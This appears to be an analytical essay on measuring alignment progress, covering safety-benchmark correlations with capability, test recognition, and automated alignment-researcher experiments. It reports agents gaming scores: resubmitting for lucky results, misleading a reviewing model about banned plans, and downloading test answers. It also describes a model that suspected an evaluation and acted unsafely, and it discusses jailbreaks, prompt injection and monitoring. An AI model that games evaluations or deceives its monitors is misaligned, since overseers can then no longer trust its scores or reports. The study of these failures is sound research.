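GPQA and QuALITY, the two oversight benchmarks, are question-answering tests that researchers use to study how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. The output of such a study is the improvement in the supervisors' judgment, and the model's own accuracy is only part of the set-up. The benchmarks' high correlations show that a rise in accuracy across models is not progress in oversight, but they provide little evidence about whether the oversight methods work.

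Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For calibration measures, Ren and colleagues used a model's accuracy on the same test instead of the capability score. The Brier score adds a model's squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across models, this second term dominates, so the Brier score ranks models almost exactly by accuracy. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error leaves that term out, and its correlation with accuracy is only 20.1 per cent.

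Some scores fall as capability rises. More capable models were more sycophantic, more often giving the answer a user seemed to want. They also knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which lowers their WMDP score. WMDP concerns misuse by people, so it measures AI safety in the broad sense rather than alignment.

The 40 per cent threshold applies to the signed correlation, so −49.9 per cent counts as low even though it is further from zero than the threshold. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Safety scores decided by coin tosses would also have a correlation with capability close to zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the same data and finds that many of the benchmarks with low capabilities correlations barely correlate with one another, except for three sets of jailbreaks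 (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The benchmarks that barely correlate may measure separate traits, or some may mostly measure noise.

Twenty-six models is also a small sample for this calculation. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to nearly 70 per cent. They are not fully independent, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally doesn't change much for base models, but the correlations for both bias benchmarks in the table change sign. The broad contrast between TruthfulQA and jailbreaks is convincing, but I would not rely on whether a particular benchmark falls just above or below the threshold.

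### Evidence from newer models

The table covers models that companies have long since replaced. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran a partial replication with 53 models, including GPT-5 nano from August 2025. They used 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. Ignoring the sign of the correlations, the average gap was 0.04.

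Desai and colleagues then split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, including the overlap with capability, so the overlap is not confined to older models. However, 0.04 is a small margin, and Desai and colleagues did not calculate one overall capability score as Ren and colleagues did.

They found a larger difference in agreement between benchmarks of the same thing, with an average correlation 0.29 higher for pairs testing the same capability than for pairs testing the same safety concept. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge also resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. An average of several safety benchmarks may therefore depend heavily on which ones it includes and how they are scored. HELM Safety nevertheless averages five benchmarks into one score. *Searching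 for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) says people commonly read that score as a measurement of model safety.

The choice of models can matter just as much. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across eighteen models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the eighteen at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

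One estimate of how capability relates to avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios changed from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. The estimates are uncertain enough that the change may be due to chance. Benchmark papers often don't address this kind of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in nearly every paper, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16 per cent of the papers in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

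### Adjusting a safety score for capability

The obvious remedy is to subtract the part of a safety score that capability predicts. Suppose a group of existing models falls close to this line, with safety scored out of 100:

predicted safety score = 40 + 5 × capability score

The residual is a model's actual score minus its predicted score. One company's old model scores 2 on capability and 51 on safety, and its new model scores 6 on capability and 72 on safety. A second company retrains its old model with a new safety method, which raises the safety score to 60 and leaves capability unchanged.

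| Model | Capability | Safety score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, either company | 2 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| First company's new model | 6 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Second company's retrained model | 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The first company's score rose by 21 points and its residual by 1, while the second company's score and residual both rose by 9. The second company therefore made far more progress beyond what its capability gains would predict.

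The adjustment can also show progress that doesn't appear in raw scores. For example, if a sycophancy benchmark follows the line 80 − 5 × capability, and a company's score stays at 70 while capability rises from 2 to 6, the predicted score falls from 70 to 50 and the residual rises from 0 to 20. The increase reflects the company's success in stopping sycophancy from getting worse as capability rose.

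Wang and colleagues used a version of this method based on ranks. They ranked models on a mix of two knowledge tests and on two safety measures, one from AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and one from a set of jailbreaks. They then removed from each safety ranking what the knowledge ranking predicted, and correlated the remainders. The adjusted correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, so something besides knowledge makes some models refuse harmful requests more consistently. But a knowledge test may miss skill at using tools, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. An agent could therefore rank as safer than its knowledge predicts because it tried the harmful tasks and failed.

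The regression line also has to stay fixed to measure progress over time. Ordinary regression makes the residuals average zero, so refitting the line to each year's models would show no average progress in any year, even if researchers had made some.

### When the adjustment removes real progress

A high correlation between safety scores and capabilities doesn't show that safety research contributed little. Suppose every developer adopts a method that adds 10 points to every model's safety score. All the models become safer, but their ranking and the correlation stay the same.

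Ren and colleagues' calibration data contain a similar case, except that calibration got worse. RMS calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, but Ren and colleagues report no major change in its correlation with accuracy. Training models as assistants worsened calibration with little effect on the correlation, so an equally widespread improvement could also leave the correlation almost unchanged.

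The 10-point gain would appear as a residual if the line were fitted only to models that predate the method. But if the fit includes models from several years, the regression may attribute gains from safety research to capability. The line in the example would also appear if capability had no effect on safety, new methods added 10 points a year, and capability happened to rise by 2 a year. Every residual would be zero, and an analyst would conclude that the safety researchers had achieved nothing. The American productivity data had much the same problem.

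Some methods make a model both safer and more capable. Learning from human feedback is probably one of them, and measuring its inventors' output by the residual would count only the part of the safety gain that capability does not predict.

A benchmark's correlation with capabilities can even rise because safety research succeeded. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. A new defence that made models harder to jailbreak as they grew would be a major achievement, because researchers could turn to other problems, and it would also raise the benchmark's correlation with capabilities.

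Comparing the same model's scores with and without a safety method is the cleanest way to separate the two causes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this approach but think researchers tend to abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easier way to raise scores. Such experiments also measure individual gains, which cannot simply be added up to give the field's total progress, because two defences may stop the same attacks.

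Comparing companies gives weaker evidence but covers finished products. In Wang and colleagues' data, Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Lite score 44 and 42 per cent on GPQA, but their safety scores on AgentHarm are 0.24 and 0.76. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in one safety measure and more than half in another. Something about how companies build models therefore affects safety beyond what knowledge tests predict. It may be safety research, but it could also be training data or a commercial decision about how often a model should refuse.

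Desai and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. They counted these refusals as wrong answers, so its accuracy could not exceed 33.4 per cent, however much it knew about weapons. Among the 2024 models, capability had an almost perfect negative correlation with this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals show that a developer can depart from that trend if it chooses to.

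### Ceilings and training towards the test

A benchmark stops recording progress once models reach its highest possible score. Wang and colleagues tried a single jailbreak on 22 models, and 11 refused every request, so further improvement in those 11 could not have raised their scores. When they averaged the results over three jailbreaks, no model had the highest possible score. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that most models scored around 100 per cent on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions. Two years later, Desai and colleagues had to drop its less ambiguous questions for the same reason.

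Benchmark ceilings make output appear to slow down, so an estimate of returns will be too low even if researchers are as productive as before. Ceilings also make the capability adjustment unreliable. In the example, the line predicts a safety score of 105 out of 100 at a capability score of 13. Near the top, the apparent size of a gain depends on the choice of scale, since a rise from 98 to 99.9 per cent adds less than two points but cuts failures by a factor of 20.

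Researchers can write a harder version of a benchmark, but they then have to run both versions on some of the same models to connect the two series of scores. Even an unchanged benchmark may come to measure something else. Ren and colleagues think ANLI, whose questions were designed to be difficult for earlier language models, may have measured a distinct kind of robustness in those models. By 2024, it ranked models much as a capability test would.

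Developers can also raise a score without making a model safer. They may train on the benchmark's questions, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, lists leakage and saturation among the problems that make many public benchmarks invalid. Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to say how much of the measured progress comes from leakage.

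A model may score well on a safety benchmark by following a crude rule. R-Judge asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculate that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on its headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Similarly, a chatbot can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A time series based on refusals alone would therefore count growing caution as progress. Adjusting for capability wouldn't help, because a more cautious model isn't necessarily more capable. Benchmark gains produced by AI agents should be interpreted with the same care.

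### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that nobody has trained for may give misleading results if models can recognise it as a test. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, their scores will improve from year to year even if their conduct in ordinary use stays the same.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports how often models appeared to suspect a test in hazardous tasks where their reasoning was visible. They did so in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of episodes in which they went on controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others.

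The suspicion may not cause this gap, since an obviously dangerous request might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, then took the dangerous action anyway because it decided that was probably the expected response. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of evaluation awareness on outcomes.

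If suspicion caused the whole 15-point gap, a model that suspected a test in 19 per cent of episodes would act unsafely about 3 points more often in real use than in the test. That is a modest error for a single model. For a series of models, it matters more whether the error grows with each generation, which is hard to check when the models' reasoning is hidden.

Other research gives no simple correction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicates the phenomenon on 37 open models and argues that different tests of awareness measure different things. Studies summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that changing a model's awareness of being tested affects its safety behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. Training may also teach a model facts about evaluations that lead it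 to act more safely without mentioning a test in its reasoning, and discarding the episodes in which a model voices suspicion would not remove this effect.

### Research that no benchmark records

Ren and colleagues left out transparency and the detection of anomalies and trojans (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Existing benchmarks also tend to test situations that are easy to stage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use isolated, single-turn exchanges. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 agent benchmarks run in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. Most of these benchmarks would probably miss a failure that develops over weeks of real work.

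Much alignment research isn't meant to change a model's answers. Control researchers could make a company much safer by improving how it monitors its models, without changing the models' scores. Interpretability researchers may find out why a model misbehaves years before anyone uses the finding in training. Interpretability was one of the largest topics in Silva's count, so benchmark scores miss a large part of what the field does.

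Good research can lower average safety scores. When researchers discover a new kind of failure and build the first benchmark for it, existing models are likely to do badly on it. Adding that benchmark would then lower the average, even though the discovery is progress.

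## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments with little human help. Experiments with these agents avoid two problems with the historical record. The experimenter decides how many agents work and for how long, so effort doesn't rise and fall with funding or how promising the field looks. The experimenter also tests the same model before and after applying each method, using a fixed set of tests, so a gain can't come from a newer and more capable model.

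These conditions are close to ideal for estimating λ, the exponent for people working at the same time. Someone could give the same alignment problem to teams of one, two, four and eight agents, repeat each run several times, and measure how much faster the larger teams progress. But so far the main alignment experiments have mostly compared teams of the same size, and the more detailed figures on team size come from general machine learning.

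### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels a set of training examples and gets some of them wrong. The researcher has to train a stronger model as well as possible using only those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

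PGR = (method's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a method that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents started with the humans' code, so their score partly reflects human work.

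The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Some used this to try one random seed after another and keep the one that happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, which let it score well without using the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues tried hard to remove such shortcuts, but agents kept finding them in mathematics and coding. The researchers therefore used those two subjects only to check whether methods found on the chat task worked elsewhere.

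One of the two methods they checked worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they didn't get a good enough signal out of the larger model, and think a better technique might succeed. Still, anyone who measured output by PGR would have recorded the problem as almost solved, when the method did not yet work in production training, where a company would need it.

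### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each failure, the target was a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

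Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel until the scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and a separate program scored the result. Agents could read one another's results and build on one another's code. The rules banned training on benchmark questions or on answers written by a stronger model, so an agent could not teach the target to imitate a better-behaved model.

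For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60 per cent of the headroom. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so a method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent scores 43 per cent, although its ordinary average is 63 per cent. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before scores zero. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

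Scores rose for all ten failures, and the best method against deception closed 82 per cent of the headroom. The leading method also beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, one for each failure, which the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which one model talks to another for several turns and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

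The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of them (2.4 per cent) and excluded those. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewing model about a banned plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The rate includes only cheating that a monitoring model detected, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for its score could tamper with the scoring program or choose which runs to report.

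In the last test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The comparison may overstate how much alignment the agent achieved for so little effort, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent, whereas Anthropic's full training presumably had aims beyond these ten failures.

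### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also hired 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea as its proposer described it and trained the target model with three random seeds. On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

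The agents saw their scores and could revise their methods, while the humans did neither. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This suggests that the untested ideas often failed because they hadn't been tuned. Under a geometric mean, one badly chosen learning rate can reduce a good idea's score to zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

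The number of attempts also differed. The agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans submitted about four ideas per failure. Even if agents and humans had equally good ideas on average, the best of 150 would usually beat the best of four. So the comparison is better evidence that agents can produce many attempts cheaply than that each attempt is good. The cost comparison strongly favors the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the GPUs, while one idea that took a researcher eight hours cost $1,200.

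Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

### How scores change with the size of the team

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest figures on team size. Its agents worked on 30 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build models to make predictions from a data set. The competitions involve general machine learning, with no alignment content. An agent's score is the percentile rank it would have had among the human entrants, so a score of 75 means it would have beaten three-quarters of them.

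Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran teams of one, two, four and eight workers for 72 hours and fitted this curve to the results, where N is the number of workers and t the time in hours:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The table gives the observed percentile ranks, followed in brackets by the values that the curve gives with logarithms to base 10.

| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
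|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 (41.5) | 56.8 (57.4) | 63.5 (63.0) |
| 4 | 56.9 (54.7) | 71.2 (69.7) | 76.5 (74.4) |
| 8 | 59.9 (59.6) | 71.8 (73.8) | 76.0 (78.0) |

Going from one worker to four added 13 to 16 points, while adding four more added three points after 3 hours and nothing noticeable after 24 or 72. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain from the last four workers. The fitted curve predicts such a gain, and predicts a score of 80.8 for sixteen workers after 72 hours. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula in which returns diminish and the score never passes 100, so the close fit is weak evidence about what happens with much larger teams.

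The estimated returns also depend on the scale used to measure performance. After 72 hours, the percentile rank, P, is 20 per cent higher for eight workers than for one. If P were proportional to a power of the number of workers, the exponent would be 0.09. On the scale g = P/(100 − P), which has no upper limit, eight workers score 82 per cent higher than one, and the corresponding exponent is 0.29. The data do not establish either scale as the correct measure of research output.

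Adding workers seems to have increased the speed of progress more than the final score. Eight workers reached 59.9 in 3 hours, and one worker reached 56.8 in 24 hours, so with the same 24 worker-hours the larger team did at least as well. With 144 worker-hours, it was 7.5 points ahead. Eight workers therefore progressed about eight times as fast as one, which would put λ in the Jones law near 1, and the small gain in the final score mostly reflects how hard it is to improve on the best human entrants. The history of a whole field seldom lets anyone separate the effect of adding workers from the difficulty of further progress, but a similar experiment on an alignment problem could. That experiment would also need to separate researchers from hardware, because every added worker here came with its own GPU and the results describe returns to both together.

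Sharing also mattered. When eight workers could not build on one another's solutions, they reached 65.2 after 72 hours, barely better than a single worker. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents speed up GPU programs. Compared with working independently, sharing findings produced a faster program in five of seven cases and a slower one in two. Sharing combined with specialised roles produced the fastest program in all seven. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

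Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested how much of a team's advantage comes from using more computation. They trained a model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, on tasks such as mathematical proofs and financial analysis. The organisation scored 39.0 per cent on a proof benchmark, compared with 23.8 per cent for a single agent. But across their benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain. The organisation's main advantage was finishing in about a third of the time. A study that compares one agent with eight without accounting for how much text they write would wrongly attribute most of this gain to the number of agents.

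There is much less evidence on alignment tasks. Zhou and colleagues included one, making a model resist jailbreaks, and compared their team of coordinated agents with a single standard coding agent. Each agent in either system had two hours. With a weaker model doing the research, the team raised the score from 11.3 to 35.5, but with GPT-6 Astra both systems scored about 81. The benefit of using a team on one problem may therefore depend almost entirely on how capable each agent is.

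Chen and colleagues tested how their agents worked together on sycophancy, but did not vary the number of agents in these tests. The headroom closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent without the shared forum, and from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent without the literature survey. Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive because each condition had a single run. The two starting figures differ by about 6 percentage points, roughly as much as the fall without the forum.

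Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues got different results when they gave agents different starting ideas. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, and the team whose members each started with a different research direction improved faster and finished higher. Agents on the other team quickly converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each kind, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas. Those agents started with a wider range of methods but converged within about 20 attempts. Agents that share a leaderboard have an obvious reason to copy the leader. If that happens on most problems, the number of new ideas will grow more slowly than the number of agents, and λ will be lower than it would be for a team of people who each want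 to publish something different.

### The best of many noisy scores

Larger teams try more methods, and experimenters usually report the best one. This can create apparent returns to research effort even when the extra research is worthless. Suppose every method an agent can think of closes exactly 30 per cent of the headroom, but the evaluation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best score will be as follows.

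| Methods tried | Best score's excess, in standard deviations of noise | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 36.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 39.0% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 40.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 43.0% |

A team that tries 150 methods will seem to have done 1.6 points better than a team that tries 50, although no method is better than any other. The best score so far can never fall, so a graph of it will look like steady progress. One of the agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An honest team that tries many similar methods benefits from chance in the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' top score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results.

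In practice, methods differ in quality, so trying more of them produces a real gain as well as a false one. Suppose that the true quality of methods also varies, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the best of 150 methods will score about 45 per cent. Half of the variance is noise, so half of the winner's lead over the average is too, and its true score is about 37.5 per cent. Tripling the number of methods from 50 to 150 raises the best observed score by about 2.3 points but the winner's true quality by only about 1.1, so estimating returns from the leaderboard would give about twice the correct figure.

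A held-out test removes this bias if the experimenters choose the winner first, then score it on new data, and don't use the new score to make any further choice. The lucky errors that helped the winner do not carry over to the new data, so in the example its average score falls back to 37.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to pick among the top few methods before testing larger models and running Petri, so they treat Petri as the final test for the methods they picked. This selection does not affect their result that the leading method improved all ten held-out scores, because they took that method straight from the top of the leaderboard.

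Testing on new questions from the same benchmark would correct for luck, but it would not show whether a method works only on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested for this by giving teams a single benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on the benchmark it was built for. It closed 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse by 11.9 per cent of the headroom. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team made clear progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Those teams trained and scored 453 methods in total, and an output measure based on each team's own benchmark would have recorded a lot of progress.

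Even a leaderboard based on several benchmarks may not measure real improvement near the top. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each method they took from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. The audits detected almost no improvement from the middle to the top. For deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, where lower scores are safer. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1.

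Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small target models may already be as safe as they can get, or progress may be continuing too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. These explanations have different implications for returns to research. If the first is right, better benchmarks would make the same agents productive again. With the second, though, we could infer little from these results about research on large models.

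Poor evaluation can also hide real returns. In the Kaggle experiments, Hambardzumyan and colleagues normally hid the scoring labels from the agents, used the same data split throughout, and chose the final entry on a separate set. Under these conditions, the team of eight improved from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. When the agents instead scored their own work on splits they made themselves, the team scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. From these figures alone, the two extra days of research would seem to have added nothing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lucky splits and scoring errors that misdirected the search.

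Even a clean evaluation does not show where a good answer came from. Winning Kaggle solutions are often public, so a longer search may only give a model more chances to recall one. On a different set of 20 research tasks, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents beat the best published result on 11, but a manual check of the code found problems with five of those 11 results. In one case, the agent had downloaded the test answers and looked them up.

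### Research without a score

All of these experiments depend on someone having decided beforehand what counts as success. Wen and colleagues' agents tried to raise the PGR, but people had invented the weak-to-strong problem and the PGR some years earlier, with no score for judging whether that was a good idea. Some alignment research aims to raise a score, and some is conceptual, such as working out what a score should measure or whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. AAR experiments estimate output only for the first kind.

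Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the second kind matters most for advanced AI. In their account, an automated research programme should end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers cannot check this estimate directly, because that would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and waiting to see whether it did. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system.

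Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, since nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people do it reliably. They are much less reliable at deciding what a new experiment implies about a future AI system. Expert judgment has been flawed in other fields too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in a substance that carried light waves, although they had no good evidence for it.

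Physicists recovered from the mistake because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. They also expect errors in automated research to be harder to find than human errors, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and because agents may make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent tests a model for scheming but puts the word "scheming" in a file name that the model can read.

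This is a problem for measurement as well as safety, because accepted work will overstate progress if reviewers accept flawed work. The overstatement will grow as agents get better at producing convincing results. But agents don't always convince reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a study of open problems in which experts rejected both papers by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It warns that most such tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which score far higher on one recent test of scientific work.

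### Results that share their errors

Bowkis and colleagues' other main concern is how researchers combine results. Two studies that rest on the same assumption can both be wrong for the same reason, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to. Human researchers already share methods and biases. Copies of one AI model also share their weights and training data, so their errors may be even more alike.

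A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity with errors of the same size, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ (rho). The average of the n studies is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of studies = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, 10 studies count as about 5.3 independent ones and 100 count as about 9.2. Going from 100 to 200 raises the effective number by only 4 per cent, and it can never exceed 10. Treating the 100 studies as independent would also make their average seem more than three times as precise as it is. If research by copies of one model had a ρ of 0.3, 100 of their studies would count as about 3.3 independent ones, less than the 5.3 from 10 studies with a ρ of 0.1.

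These values of ρ are invented, and measuring the real ones would be hard because it requires knowing the errors of many studies. The formula also applies only when studies address the same question. Two agents that fix two different failures have made two contributions, however similar the agents are. The formula is therefore a reason to expect low returns from gathering more evidence that a given system is safe, but it is little help in estimating the returns to finding new training methods.

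### The case for fixing what can be measured

Some researchers reply that much useful alignment work can be scored. Companies already deploy models that deceive users, flatter them or obey hidden instructions, and public benchmarks measure all three. Chen and colleagues argue that people still fix such failures slowly, one experiment at a time. They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because tests chosen in advance show whether a fix works. A wrong idea about sycophancy, for example, will usually lead to a bad score on these tests.

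*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also raises the practical concern that alignment may need a lot of labour quickly, while human researchers are slow and few. Wen and colleagues add that giving agents the well-specified problems would free people for the vaguer and riskier ones. They expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They also think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could eventually help with research that has no score.

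Bowkis and colleagues could accept most of this, since they are concerned with the judgments that remain once agents have raised the scores. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only after days of autonomous work. An agent that can try a method in 30 minutes can test hundreds of ideas, but it would test far fewer if each test took a week.

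The remaining disagreement is over how much of alignment has a usable score, and the returns to adding agents depend heavily on the answer. Suppose half of the working time alignment needs goes to problems with a score, and agents can help only with those. Even if agents solved them instantly and perfectly, the field would move at most twice as fast, however many agents a company ran. If nine-tenths of the time went to problems with a score, the limit would be ten times as fast.

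## Expert judgment of how far the field has come

Alignment researchers can judge work that has no score, and they can decide that one theoretical result matters more than fifty routine papers. They can also give credit for negative results. Mathematicians have tried for 55 years to settle whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve). They have not succeeded, but they have ruled out three lines of attack. An expert might call this the main thing they have learned, though it would not count in a tally of solved problems. Similarly, alignment researchers needed to know that a promising weak-to-strong method had failed in Anthropic's production training, even though the failure added nothing to any leaderboard.

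Experts may also know things about work inside companies that a count of papers cannot show. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. In the discussion under his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he reported that Anthropic still relies extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

Expert judgment could serve as the output series in the Jones law only if comparable groups of people answered the same question at several dates. Existing surveys fall well short of this.

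### What the surveys asked

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to talk about AI safety. On a whiteboard, they drew their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They then tried to do the same for when alignment would be solved. Very few had ever thought about that question, and their forecasts ended at 2037.

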